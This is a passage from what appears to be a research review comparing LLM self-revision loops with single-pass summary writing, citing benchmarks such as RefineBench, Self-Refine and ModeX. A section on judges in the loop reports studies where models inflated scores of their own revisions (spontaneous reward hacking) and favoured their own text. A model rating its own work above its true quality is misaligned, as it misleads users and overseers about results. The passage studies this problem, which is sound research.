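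Even for reasoning, the negative result may be overstated. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) inserted errors into the working of several open models on maths problems. The models often corrected the errors as they continued writing, even without special training in long reasoning. An inserted error is probably easier for a model to notice than its own, because the model might not have written it. The experiment therefore shows that models can recover from a mistake, but it doesn't show how often they notice their own.

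### RefineBench

*RefineBench* (November 2025) is the largest direct comparison of revision with and without outside feedback. Lee and colleagues collected 1,000 problems in 11 domains, including essay questions from South Korean universities, California bar exam questions, and statistics problems. Mathematics makes up 32% of the set, humanities and social science 19%, and law 14%. Each problem has a checklist of about ten yes-or-no requirements. Models wrote most of the checklists from reference answers, and the researchers revised them by hand. Six experts with doctorates judged 96% of 854 sampled checklist items appropriate.

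Models get no feedback in self-refinement, while in guided refinement they get a list of the requirements that their last answer failed. Both settings allow up to five turns, including the original answer. An answer passes only if the judge, GPT-4.1, finds that it meets every requirement. The table gives the percentage of problems that ten of the 34 models passed.

| Model | First answer | Turn 5, no feedback | Turn 2, guided | Turn 5, guided |
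|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5 | 31.3 | 76.4 | 94.7 |
| GPT-5 | 27.5 | 29.1 | 64.8 | 79.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.4 | 21.8 | 76.9 | 95.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 22.9 | 25.5 | 63.9 | 88.7 |
| o3-mini | 19.5 | 18.7 | 74.8 | 98.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 18.7 | 20.8 | 81.7 | 98.4 |
| GPT-4o | 8.3 | 6.9 | 44.9 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8.1 | 7.9 | 57.6 | 91.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7 | 4.6 | 43.2 | 69.7 |
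| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.4 | 1.0 | 15.9 | 30.1 |

No model gained more than 2.6 points without feedback, but with feedback, most of the large models passed at least 70% of the problems by turn five. Small models had trouble even with feedback, so not all models carry out instructions well.

Lee and colleagues then tested whether the models failed to see what was missing or failed to fix it. They gave two models the full checklist after the first answer, without saying which items the answer had failed. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 75.8% by turn five and Llama 3.1 70B reached 48.2%. For both models, the checklist closed about two-thirds of the gap between revising alone and revising with a list of failures, so the models could do much of the checking themselves once they knew the requirements. In another test, models that received feedback on half of the items fixed those and made little progress on the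 rest.

This makes RefineBench good evidence that models need to know what the reader wants, but weaker evidence that they cannot find their own errors. A bar exam marker has a list of points in mind that the question does not state, and a model could not discover that list by rereading. The checklists also come from reference answers, so some items may reveal part of the answer. In that case, guided refinement resembles Huang and colleagues' experiment with known answers, and the scores near 100% show what a model can do with an ideal critic. A fair single-pass comparison would put the checklist in the first prompt, but the main comparisons supply it only after the first answer.

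The results also varied by subject, which matters for prose because the law answers are essays. In law, Claude Opus 4.1 gained 7.8 points without feedback and Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 5.0. Both gained little in mathematics and statistics, while GPT-5 did better in those subjects than in law.

DeepSeek-R1 shows one way self-refinement can stall. Its reasoning got about 70% shorter after the first turn and contained far fewer signs of checking. It mostly confirmed that its previous answer was consistent. Between the first and second turns, only 1.4% of its results changed from wrong to right, while 2.6% changed from right to wrong. More turns would probably not have helped other models either, since models that revised for longer tended to score lower.

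The checklists measure whether an answer meets its requirements, so the benchmark does not directly measure faithfulness. All the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### What can enter the loop when a system corrects a summary

Systems that correct summaries get outside information by having a model reread the source text, retrieving new evidence, or getting a different model's judgement. The evidence is strongest for rereading the source, although this is outside information only in a weak sense, because the model that wrote the summary already had it. The gains from a different model's judgement are smaller, and there is little evidence that retrieving new material helps. User feedback is another kind of outside information, and it matters most for research reports, where a reader's needs are harder to guess.

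### Reading the source again

*MAMM-Refine* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared a vague request to improve a summary with a three-step process. In that process, a model labels each sentence as supported or unsupported by the source, describes the error in each unsupported sentence and suggests a fix, then rewrites the summary using those criticisms. MiniCheck, a trained model, scored how well the source supports each sentence on a scale from 0 to 100.

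| Version | Interviews | Meetings | Chatbot conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original summaries | 74.4 | 82.1 | 77.6 |
| GPT-4o, asked only to improve the summary | 77.6 | 76.9 | 75.8 |
| GPT-4o, all three steps | 79.2 | 86.6 | 80.5 |
| GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all three steps | 82.4 | 87.4 | 81.5 |

On the meetings, a simple request to improve the summary lowered faithfulness by 5.2 points, while the three-step process raised it by 4.5. GPT-4o had the same source text both times but did better when it had to answer a narrow question about each sentence. This supports the objection that spotting an error can be easier than avoiding it.

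Another of their tests supports the opposing view that finding errors is the hard part. When the researchers gave GPT-4o only sentences people had marked as unfaithful, it identified the same error as the human annotator 95% of the time. When models first had to find the unfaithful sentences, the figure fell to 67%, and almost all of the difference came from errors the models missed. A person can therefore supply useful information by pointing out a bad sentence, even without explaining what is wrong with it.

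The experiment does not show whether GPT-4o can improve a summary it has just written, because five different systems wrote the original summaries of interviews and meetings. It also did not measure coverage or fluency, even though deleting doubtful sentences would raise the average MiniCheck score.

Lee, Li and Ouyang (2025), in *Multi-round, Chain-of-thought Post-editing for Unfaithful Summaries*, measured some of these side effects. In their system, a critic rates a news summary from 1 to 5 for faithfulness. If the summary scores below 5, the same model edits it in a separate session and the critic rates the new version, for at most five rounds. They tested four editing prompts. One asked only for an edit, and the other three asked the model first to find the faulty phrase, name the type of error, or do both.

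The original summaries came from FRANK, a collection of news summaries by older systems in which people labeled each error. The automatic scores below are for Mixtral 8x7B. QAFactEval scores a summary by generating questions about it and checking the answers against the article. Higher scores are better on every measure. The last column is from a separate test in which people judged 292 summaries edited by GPT-4.

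| Prompt | QAFactEval | DAE | FactCC | Faulty summaries changed | People judged consistent (GPT-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (No editing) | 2.43 | 0.795 | 0.374 | | |
| Edit only | 3.43 | 0.935 | 0.345 | 96% | not tested |
| Find the phrase, then edit | 3.50 | 0.941 | 0.403 | 91% | 65% |
| Name the error type, then edit | 3.39 | 0.929 | 0.371 | 89% | 55% |
| Find the phrase, name the type, then edit | 3.47 | 0.931 | 0.433 | 84% | 70% |

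The paper's "editing success rate" is the share of faulty summaries that were changed, including those that were still wrong afterwards. The human judgements are a better measure of success, and by that measure about a third of the summaries still contained an error after the better prompts. Scores from two of the three automatic checkers rose sharply, while FactCC's hardly moved.

People rated 100 summaries before and after GPT-4 found and edited the faulty phrase, and the edited versions scored higher. Fluency rose from 3.57 to 3.77 out of 5, relevance from 3.55 to 3.83, and consistency from 3.47 to 3.73. Coherence rose the most, from 3.22 to 3.68, so part of the benefit probably came from a stronger model rewriting clumsy summaries. The researchers acknowledge that they did not test summaries written by language models like GPT-4.

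The researchers report an improvement of about 50% between the first and last rounds. They plot the scores for each round but don't give success rates. Most summaries left the loop within four rounds. A summary leaves when the critic approves it, but even the best of the four models, Llama 3.3 70B, reached a balanced accuracy of only about 75%. This measure gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful summaries, so guessing would score 50%.

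In one example, a bad critic accepted a summary that had become less faithful during revision. The original summary reported a Russian bill on issuing passports to Russia's own citizens. In the first round, Mixtral changed this to Ukrainian citizens and added that they faced a "brown threat", misusing a phrase from the article. In the second round, it removed the phrase but moved further from the original topic. The third version described details of the bill's conditions, and its QAFactEval score was 1.53, down from 3.86 after the first round. The critic rated this version fully faithful, and the loop ended.

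The same study gives a reason to doubt that a model always needs help locating errors. Mixtral's edits were no more faithful overall when it was told which phrase human annotators had marked than when it chose the phrase itself, although its choices matched the annotators' poorly. The summaries in this test were single sentences, and an annotator sometimes marked the whole sentence, which does little to locate the error. Telling Mixtral the correct type of error did help.

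### Turning failed questions into instructions

*LongSumEval* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) made rereading more systematic for long documents. A model writes 6 to 12 questions about the document's main points and tries to answer them from the summary alone. Each question it cannot answer becomes an instruction to add the missing information. The model also writes 4 to 10 questions and answers from the summary, then answers the same questions from the document. Where the answers differ, the document's answer becomes a correction.

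The draft summary of the library notice would not answer "Where can readers borrow books?", so the system would ask for that information to be added. The summary would answer "What happened before the repairs?" with "a storm", but the notice would not answer that question, so the system would flag the storm. The system addresses missing information first, then incorrect facts once coverage is high enough. Scores run from 0 to 1.

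| Source documents | Coverage, first summary | Coverage, revised | Consistency, first summary | Consistency, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents | 0.549 | 0.767 | 0.820 | 0.875 |
| CNN articles | 0.632 | 0.737 | 0.757 | 0.807 |
| Daily Mail articles | 0.644 | 0.701 | 0.785 | 0.786 |
| Scientific papers | 0.532 | 0.586 | 0.778 | 0.732 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.535 | 0.725 | 0.762 | 0.796 |

Coverage rose for all five kinds of document, but consistency rose much less and fell for scientific papers. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that a model asked to add material from a long document is more likely to pick up passages that do not fit the context. They recommend revising only weak summaries and correcting facts before adding material.

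The real improvement is probably smaller than these gains suggest. The checker that wrote the instructions also scored the results, so a summary that answered the checker's questions would naturally score better. Human evaluators thought only 60% of the question sets covered everything a summary should address, so a summary could pass despite being incomplete. The researchers also report consistency gains of 28% to 47% for summaries that started with low scores, but some of these would have scored higher on a second attempt by chance. They did not measure fluency after revision or compare their detailed instructions with a plain request to improve the summary.

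The information in this system still comes from the source, as did the extracted facts in SummIt and much of the feedback in ReFeed. The extracted facts helped a single pass more than they helped revision, while the feedback improved faithfulness even in a model without special training. Rereading the source therefore seems worthwhile, but it doesn't have to happen after a draft.

### Retrieving new evidence

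*Cross-platform epistemic verification for improving factual reliability in AI-generated news summarization* (Xie and Ni, 2026) describes MECV, a system that corrects summaries using both the source article and outside evidence. MECV splits a summary into at most ten claims. For each claim it collects the first 2,000 characters of the article, the introductions of three Wikipedia articles and five web search results. GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-Chat each rate how strongly this evidence contradicts the claim, from 0 to 1. If the average rating is above 0.5, a third model, Qwen-Plus, writes a correction plan stating what is wrong and what should replace it, then changes only the words that the plan covers. The process can repeat up to three times.

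The test set contained 100 news summaries, 43 of them faithful and 57 with a planted error such as a changed name, date or number. The system left the faithful summaries alone, which is a strength because other editors often change correct text, but it also left most of the errors in place. A language model's factuality score for all 100 summaries rose from 81 to 82 out of 100. For the 57 faulty summaries, that score rose from 67 to 69, and the average probability that a summary agreed with a correct reference version rose from 21% to 25%, about the gain expected from fixing two or three of the 57 errors.

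When Xie and Ni replaced Qwen-Plus with Llama 3.3 70B, the system made no edits. The two versions scored similarly because both changed so little, though Xie and Ni present the similarity as a sign of robustness. They also compare MECV with an earlier correction system, using a factuality score of 60 taken from another paper. That is far below the 81 for leaving the text unedited, so the two sets of scores are probably not comparable.

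Three people with training in journalism or related fields rated 50 summaries before and after correction without knowing which was which. Factual reliability rose from 3.72 to 4.08 out of 5, and readability fell slightly, from 4.31 to 4.27. The rise is surprisingly large for a system that edits only a small fraction of summaries. The raters did not score coverage, though such small edits could hardly have affected it.

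The experiment does not show whether Wikipedia and the web helped beyond what the article already provided. They could even reduce faithfulness. If a local website reported that a storm had damaged the library roof, MECV might keep that claim in the summary because it could be true, even though the notice does not support it. Outside evidence is better suited to checking factuality, or to tasks where the model has no complete source.

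### Asking a different model

Different models tend to make different errors, so a second model may catch errors the first one misses. Wan and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet discuss which sentences were unfaithful until they agreed or reached ten rounds. The pair was 1.6 to 2.5 points more accurate than the better model alone. Two copies of the same model were hardly better than one, and sometimes worse.

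In the full process, each model did the steps it was best at. Two copies of Claude chose between criticisms, and two copies of GPT-4o chose between rewrites. This mixed system raised MiniCheck scores by 3.2, 0.8 and 1.0 points over GPT-4o alone (see table). None of these differences was statistically significant, although the mixed system significantly improved on the original interview and meeting summaries. On 100 long answers to questions, the mixed system scored 82.0, GPT-4o alone 80.1 and the original answers 76.7. Most of the gain again came from breaking the task into steps.

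Using a second model also takes more computation, and some of its benefit may come from the extra attempts. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate maths problems for two rounds, which took nine answers in total. The copies were right 83.0% of the time, while the most common of nine independent answers was right 88.2% of the time. Summaries have no most common answer to count, so Wan and colleagues had their models choose between finished candidates. For criticisms, this worked better than having the models rewrite each other's. For the final rewrite, the two methods worked about equally well.

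## The case that one pass does as well under a fair comparison

Huang and colleagues compared debate with simply taking the most common answer. Each method used nine answers, and taking the most common one worked better. Few studies of revision match the two methods this way. Most compare a loop of several model calls with one quick draft, and some researchers think this mismatch explains much of the reported gain. They think single-pass writing does about as well as revision when both have the same resources.

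A fair comparison has to equalise four things:

- **Generated tokens.** The count has to include critiques and discarded drafts, which cost computation even though the reader never sees them.
- **Information.** In SummIt, for instance, a single pass with the same extracted facts as the revision loop produced the more faithful summaries.
- **Length.** The revised summaries that won by 77 to 9 in Sun and colleagues' test were 54% longer than the ones they beat.
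- **The judge.** A model that helped to revise a text should not also decide whether the text improved.

Diab's test, in which models continued a web text, nearly met these conditions. Left-to-right writing did better, but the models were tiny and worked without plans.

### Equal numbers of tokens

Suppose a summary takes 150 tokens and a critique takes 100. A loop that writes a draft and then critiques and rewrites it three times generates 150 + 3 × (100 + 150) = 900 tokens, enough for six single-pass summaries. The useful comparison is between the loop's final text and the best summary obtainable from those six.

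Repeated sampling is a simple way to use extra tokens on mathematics problems. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer is returned. *Sample More, Reflect Less*, published in July 2026, compared seven prompting methods with this baseline. It used three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5 (1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and 150 questions from each of two sets, one of school problems and one of competition problems. Each model answered every question 16 times, which gave the accuracy of repeated sampling at different token counts. The paper then compared each method with repeated sampling at the number of tokens that method had used.

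Across 36 comparisons, no method was reliably better than repeated sampling. Ten were reliably worse, and in all ten the model inspected or rewrote its own work. With a stricter correction for making 36 comparisons at once, only two of the ten remain. The results for Self-Refine, with three rounds of criticism and rewriting, show where the difference came from (the scores are percentages of correct answers):

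| Model size and problems | One answer | Self-Refine | Tokens Self-Refine used | Repeated sampling at that cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, school | 72.0 | 72.0 | 1,784 | 78.3 |
| 1.5 billion, competition | 47.3 | 47.3 | 3,467 | 53.6 |
| 3 billion, school | 83.3 | 83.3 | 1,436 | 88.1 |
| 3 billion, competition | 61.3 | 58.7 | 2,705 | 63.7 |
| 7 billion, school | 88.7 | 88.7 | 1,374 | 92.3 |
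| 7 billion, competition | 66.7 | 66.7 | 2,627 | 73.0 |

Self-Refine scored the same as a single answer in five of the six settings and lower in the other. Its three rounds of criticism used about five times as many tokens for no net gain, while plain repetition gained 2 to 6 points. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine was still significantly behind on both sets. The gap on competition problems is less certain, because it shrinks from 6.3 to 4.5 points and loses significance when counting only the questions that every method answered within the length limit.

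A related method, Reflexion, retries only when the model judges its own answer wrong. The smallest model judged its answers to all 300 questions right, so it never retried. Reflexion still scored well for its cost with this model, because it made only a single pass. A study of any loop that decides when to stop should therefore report how often the loop goes beyond the first pass.

These results don't transfer directly to prose. A program can count matching maths answers to find the most common one, but six summaries of one article will all be worded differently, so there is no majority answer. *Sample More, Reflect Less* acknowledges this limit and adds that criticism may well beat the weaker alternatives available for prose, such as picking one draft arbitrarily. Self-Refine was also meant largely for open-ended writing, where a critique can improve a text in many small ways.

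One part of the study bears more directly on prose such as summaries, where a model can't choose among drafts by taking the most common answer. It had the model write eight answers and pick the best, then compared that pick with the most common of the eight. The model's pick was worse by 5 to 17 points for the two smaller models. At 7 billion parameters the gap was only 1 to 2 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The larger model was still not a better judge than the count. It mostly agreed with the count, and when the two disagreed and one of them was right, the model was right in no more than a third of cases.

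### Several drafts or one revised draft

Choi and Li (2026), in *ModeX*, proposed a substitute for the majority vote that works on text. Their method, ModeX, looks for the most typical draft:

1. The model writes several drafts independently.
2. For each pair of drafts, a program measures how many words, word pairs and word triples they share, as a proportion of all those in either draft.
3. The program splits the drafts into two groups where the overlap between them is weakest, keeps the larger group, and repeats this until no clean split remains.
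4. It returns the draft that overlaps most with the rest of its group.

Choi and Li assume that errors vary from draft to draft while sound content recurs. If one of five library summaries blames a storm and the other four do not, that summary shares fewer phrases with the rest and will probably not be chosen. Choi and Li acknowledge that the method would fail if the model invented the storm in most of its drafts.

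One study compared ModeX with self-refinement on 300 CNN/DailyMail articles, using two small open models. Self-refinement rewrote the first summary four times, producing five texts, so the closest match in compute is ModeX choosing among four drafts. The scores are ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with the published highlights.

| Method | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Single pass (average of 16 runs) | 32.95 | 33.97 |
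| Self-refinement, four rounds | 29.76 | 23.97 |
| A model picks the best of four drafts | 32.91 | 34.33 |
| ModeX picks the most typical of four drafts | 33.41 | 35.01 |

Revision did worse than a single pass with both models, and ModeX did slightly better. Having a model pick the best draft made almost no difference. Revision also took longer, because each round can't start until the previous one finishes, while independent drafts can run at the same time. Qwen took 5.5 seconds per article for a single pass and 31.7 seconds for self-refinement. A faster version of ModeX with four drafts took 7.2 seconds.

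The table probably makes revision look worse than it is. The rewriting prompt only asked the model to review its last response and improve it, with a short list of general qualities such as clarity and completeness. Madaan and colleagues' method includes a separate critique of specific faults, and they found that vague feedback worked much less well. Asking for completeness may also have made the summaries longer, which would lower their overlap with the short highlights, but Choi and Li do not report lengths. On a programming test, the same kind of prompt cut Qwen's success rate from 70% to 26%, so it may have damaged the form of the answers as well as their content.

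ModeX also has an advantage under ROUGE, which rewards the shared wording that ModeX selects for. Choi and Li read some of the summaries and found that the rejected ones often missed keywords or included wrong details, but they collected no human ratings and did not measure faithfulness. The experiment is good evidence that a general request to improve a summary is a poor use of four more model calls, but it does not show whether careful revision would do worse than selecting from several drafts.

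### Judges inside the loop

When a model both guides the revision and scores the result, its scores can rise without any improvement that readers notice. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 23 college application essays. GPT-3.5 revised each essay five times and, in the same conversation, scored each version from 1 to 10 against a rubric and gave advice for the next. Three people from a group of 23 with a background in the humanities also rated each version against the same rubric.

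The judge's scores climbed well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. Pan and colleagues also had a second copy of GPT-3.5, which had not seen the exchange, score each essay, and its scores stayed close to the human ones. Both copies used the same rubric, so the inflation came from taking part in the loop and not from a general weakness of GPT-3.5 as an essay judge. The gap between the judge's scores and the human scores also became statistically insignificant when the author and judge saw different numbers of earlier versions. Using a fresh copy of the judge, which takes almost no extra effort, would have removed much of the error in this experiment.

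The inflation was weaker with GPT-4. Its scores were still too high, but in the later rounds they rose along with the human scores. The experiment shows a risk that studies of revision should rule out, but it is small and both models are old, so it doesn't show how large the problem is today.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured the same kind of error across six models on translation, maths and sentences that had to include a list of concepts. They defined a model's self-bias as the average gap between its own score for its texts and the true score:

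bias = average of (model's score − true score)

In one test, three models translated Yoruba sentences into English and revised the translations up to ten times. One graduate student scored a sample of the first and last versions. On a scale from −25 to 0, where 0 is a perfect translation, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. Gemini's overrating grew from 9.6 points to 17.6. The student's scores did not measurably improve, although an automatic measure found gains in fluency.

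In one example, GPT-4 translated a sentence about four-month-old mice as being about four rats. In two rounds of revision, it changed "At this point" to "Currently" and then "Presently", and "added" to "clarified" and then "elaborated", but it kept the four rats. GPT-4 raised its score for the translation from −11 to a perfect 0, while the human score was −11 both before and after the revisions.

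### Whether models favour their own writing

Many studies of LLM judges test whether a model prefers its own text to another model's. For revision, this preference matters mainly when the judge has revised a draft by a person or a different system, because revising brings the text closer to the judge's own style. If the judge wrote both the draft and the revision, the preference would raise both scores. Xu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase 100 translations by another system, without trying to improve them. Quality fell, but the models rated the paraphrases as better.

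Recent evidence on how strongly models prefer their own answers is mixed. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) had models judge answers against requirements that a program could check. For requirements that an answer had failed, they compared how often a judge wrongly passed its own answers and those of unrelated models. On programming tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own answers. It judged 97% of all requirements correctly, so this ratio compares two small error rates. On simple instructions such as "no commas", most judges leaned towards their own answers, but the bias was statistically clear for only two of the 12.

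The bias was stronger when a judge chose between two answers than when it checked one answer against a list. A majority vote of five models from different families reduced the bias but did not remove it. On a benchmark of medical conversations, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

The preference can extend to related models. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers to general questions. An answer got 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from a judge of its own family than from the other judges. The effect remained after they controlled for human judgements of which answer was better. Text from a judge's own family was more predictable to that judge, which statistically accounted for about three-fifths of the effect.

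Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, argue that most of the measured self-preference comes from judges' mistakes on hard questions. A model that answers a hard question badly may also judge answers to it badly, and so vote for its own answer almost at random. To separate such mistakes from favouritism, they also had the judge assess an equally poor answer by another model. If the judge is as generous to that answer, it is making a mistake, not favouring itself. On average, such mistakes explained about 90% of the self-preference they found when they repeated earlier experiments.

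For news summaries, no self-preference remained. When GPT-4's own summary of a CNN article was the worse of two, GPT-4 still put the chance that it was the better one at about 50%. It put that chance about 18 percentage points higher when the worse summary came from another model. Results were similar for BBC articles and for GPT-3.5. Each test used only 59 to 173 summaries and relied on GPT-5 to decide which summary was worse. Still, the tests suggest that the larger problem in summarisation is that judges cannot identify the worse of two summaries, and a judge from another company could have the same problem.

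### Length and order

Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, measured how much a summary's length affects LLM judges. Four open models summarised 200 science articles from the *Guardian*, and four judges compared the summaries in pairs. The longer summary won 74% of the comparisons that had a winner, although the average difference in length was only 13 or 14 words. When the researchers held every summary to a tenth of the length of its article, the average difference fell to about one word and the longer summary won 57%. The revised summaries in Sun and colleagues' test were longer by far more than 13 or 14 words, so length alone could explain many of their 77 wins.

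A longer summary can be better because it covers more, but a judge may also prefer it just for its length. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested these explanations separately, using one pair of answers in which the longer one was merely padded and another in which it was more complete. All five judges could recognise the more complete answer, but several also preferred the padded one. On a scale where 0 is no preference, a Llama model scored +0.44 in favour of padding, while Claude scored −0.12, slightly against it. A study therefore has to control length even when its judge can recognise a more complete text.

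Controlling for length does not make a judge neutral. *Blind to the Human Touch* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared human and model summaries of about 100 words each. Nine small judge models rarely chose the human summary, even over one written by a model with one billion parameters. Their preference may be partly justified, since the human summaries were CNN/DailyMail highlights, which some researchers consider poor summaries.

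The order in which the two versions appear can also affect the verdict. Once the lengths were equal, Zarei and colleagues showed the judges each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. When the judges had to name a winner, they picked the same position both times in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the judge and the layout, and so contradicted themselves. They mostly favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt. A study that always puts the revised version in the same place could therefore find a difference where there is none. Letting the judge declare a tie and having it assess each criterion before deciding cut the contradictions by 44% to 65%.

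To equalise the lengths, Zarei and colleagues used a revision loop. A program counted the words in each summary and gave the model the count, the target and the difference, and the model revised the summary until it came within 10% of the target. This worked for 796 of 800 summaries, though only 7% of one model's first drafts had met the target. The number of rounds had almost no relation to the judges' ratings. Revision was reliable here because the feedback was exact and came from outside the model, as researchers who favour outside feedback would expect.

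### When a single pass contains its own drafts

A reasoning model may draft and criticise before it answers, so its "single pass" may already contain several rounds of revision. Counting only the visible text understates the computation that pass uses. A revision loop around a reasoning model can also use more computation, because every call may begin with its own hidden reasoning.

Studies of summaries do not always separate single-pass writing with planning from single-pass writing without it. Two of the four models that Zarei and colleagues used to write summaries can reason before they answer, and the researchers kept only the final summaries. Choi and Li's single-pass prompt asked the model to state its reasoning briefly before the summary, so their baseline included a little planning.

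The evidence on whether hidden drafting helps is limited. Yuan and Zhang's test of GPT-5 at several levels of reasoning effort suggests that more hidden reasoning does not reliably make summaries more accurate.

In *From Harm to Help* (2025), a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters improved consistently with extra rounds of visible revision on open-ended tasks, as judged by GPT-4.1, while smaller ones stayed level or got worse. On maths, most of the gain came in the first round. The paper suggests that revision works best when there is an objective error to fix, which open-ended writing often lacks. The larger model's gain suggests that hidden drafting may not make visible revision redundant, though that gain was measured by a single automatic judge.

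A cleaner test would compare a reasoning model that answers once after reasoning at length with the same model working through a loop of shorter calls with visible criticism, using the same total computation for each. If the two did equally well, the advantage of revision would come from the extra computation rather than from showing the model its finished draft.

### The reply from those who favour revision

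Researchers who favour revision can answer that writing several drafts helps only if something can pick the best one. A simple statistical model shows how much depends on this. Suppose the quality of a model's drafts follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the selector's scores have a correlation of ρ with true quality. The expected gain from choosing the highest-scoring of N drafts, compared with taking one at random, is

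gain = ρ × σ × m

where m is the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is about 1.03 for four drafts, 1.35 for seven and 1.77 for sixteen. A selector with no skill (ρ = 0) gains nothing, however many drafts it sees. In LLM-ReSum, the correlation between automatic and human scores for accuracy was 0.84 on short news articles and 0.40 on long scientific papers. With seven drafts, those figures would give gains of 1.13σ and 0.54σ. Real gains would probably be smaller, because drafts by the same model are more alike than the summaries in that study, and Zarei and colleagues' judges often contradicted themselves on similar summaries.

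Extra drafts can also make a poor selector's mistakes worse. Xu and colleagues had three open models choose the best of their own translations. As the number of candidates rose from 1 to 32, the models overrated their choices by more. Mixtral's bias rose from 12.4 to 18.5 points and Llama 2's from 8.8 to 20.9. A larger set contains more translations that the model overrates, and the model picks from among them.

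The other argument for revision is that it can combine the strengths of several texts. Suppose one draft of the library summary gives the cost but omits the Mill Road branch, while another mentions the branch but wrongly blames a storm. A selector has to accept one of these faults, but a reviser can keep the cost, add the branch and leave out the storm. This advantage should grow with length, since a longer text is less likely to be good throughout.

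Some evidence comes from outside prose. *Multi-Dimensional Reference-Free Refinement for Autoformalization* (2026) compared repeated self-refinement with independent samples on translating mathematics into a language that a computer can check. With GPT-5.4, refinement did better, which the paper attributes to stronger models being better at revising. Independent sampling improved a lot with more attempts, but it improved some qualities at the expense of others. The paper's own method, which refines for several qualities at once, beat the best of eight samples when a single model did the writing, though it sometimes generated more text. A program can check part of the result in this field, so the finding may not extend to summaries.

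For prose, the best evidence for revision is still a small test by Madaan and colleagues, in which people preferred ChatGPT's revised answers to four independent ones. A more recent test with human experts gave less clear results. In *Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026), experts chose the best of several versions of an answer and said how much more work it needed. When they chose a version revised using written critiques, 52% said it needed no further improvement, compared with 42% for original answers and 41% for versions revised using votes. These differences were not statistically significant. The paper recommends revising only answers whose estimated quality falls below a usable level.

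The selector problem applies to that advice too, because something has to estimate the quality. It also applies to a revision loop, which has to decide whether each rewrite is better than the text it replaces. A judge that cannot choose between two drafts will have the same trouble choosing between a draft and its revision.

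## Whether the plan itself improves the text

A revision loop adds both plans and extra rounds to single-pass writing, and most comparisons so far change both at once. Measuring the effect of the plan requires comparing text written with and without it, using the same number of rounds.

A plan could help by narrowing each step. A model that has just written "say where readers can borrow books" only has to find that fact in the library notice and put it into words. If this helps, the model should do worse when it makes the same change without writing the plan first.

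A plan could also keep the text faithful to the source. A list of facts from the notice would not mention a storm, and a program could check the list before the model writes prose. This approach fails if models invent content in their plans as often as in their summaries, or if they add things to the text that the plan does not contain.

Finally, a person can edit the plan. This is useful only if the text changes when the plan does, and if editing the plan produces better text than writing a longer instruction.

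### Key phrases and repeated refinement

Hua and Wang (2020), in *PAIR*, measured planning and repetition separately. Their system, PAIR, wrote counter-arguments, opinion articles and news reports from a short prompt, such as a headline, and a set of key phrases. It works as follows:

1. A planning model assigns each phrase to a sentence and predicts its position there.
2. A program builds a template with the phrases in those positions and blanks everywhere else.
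3. A writing model, BART, produces a full text from the prompt, the plan and the template. It does this three times, and the system keeps the most fluent version, as scored by another language model.
4. The program blanks out the words that BART was least sure of, which gives a new template.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until BART has written the text five times.

After pass r of R, the number of blanks is

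n = (length of the text) × (1 − r/R)

With five passes, the program blanks out 80% of the words after the first pass, 60% after the second, and none after the last. The content plan stays the same throughout, and there is no edit plan, because BART's confidence determines what changes. The table gives BLEU scores, which measure overlap with the human text.

| System | Counter-arguments | Opinion articles | News reports |
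|---|---|---|---|
| Key phrases in no order, one pass | 6.78 | 11.38 | 11.61 |
| Key phrases with full plan, one pass | 34.09 | 22.17 | 33.48 |
| Key phrases with full plan, five passes | 36.09 | 23.12 | 34.37 |

The plan added 11 to 27 BLEU points, and the extra passes added 2 or less. But the plans in this test came from the same human texts that BLEU used for comparison, so they showed the model where some of the right words belonged. When the planning model predicted the positions instead, the gains shrank, and on opinion articles BLEU was about the same as with unordered phrases. Even then, the phrases came from the human text.

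Human raters also preferred the planned arguments, rating them higher on 50 examples for coherence (3.76 versus 3.28 out of 5) and relevance (3.79 versus 2.79). The same raters preferred the refined arguments to the first drafts by 53% to 33%, a clearer advantage than in the BLEU scores. Refinement mostly replaced small words and punctuation to make the text more fluent, but in news and opinion articles it often changed numbers and dates incorrectly. PAIR had no source documents, so Hua and Wang could not measure faithfulness.

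### Questions and answers as a plan

Narayan, Maynez and colleagues (2022), in *Conditional Generation with a Question-Answering Blueprint*, measured whether the plan itself improves the text. Their plans are lists of questions with answers, such as "When did the library close? 3 March". A model generated many questions about each human-written summary to make training examples. Filters then removed questions that got a different answer in a second check and kept at most one question per claim.

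The researchers trained LongT5, a three-billion-parameter model for long inputs, to plan in different ways. One version wrote the whole plan and then the summary. Another planned and wrote one sentence at a time. Both were single-pass generation because neither revised earlier sentences. The table gives the percentage of sentences that the source supported, according to a separately trained checking model.

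| Version | Answers from web pages | Wikipedia introductions | TV episode summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan | 82.5 | 56.1 | 8.4 |
| Whole plan first | 83.6 | 60.6 | 8.5 |
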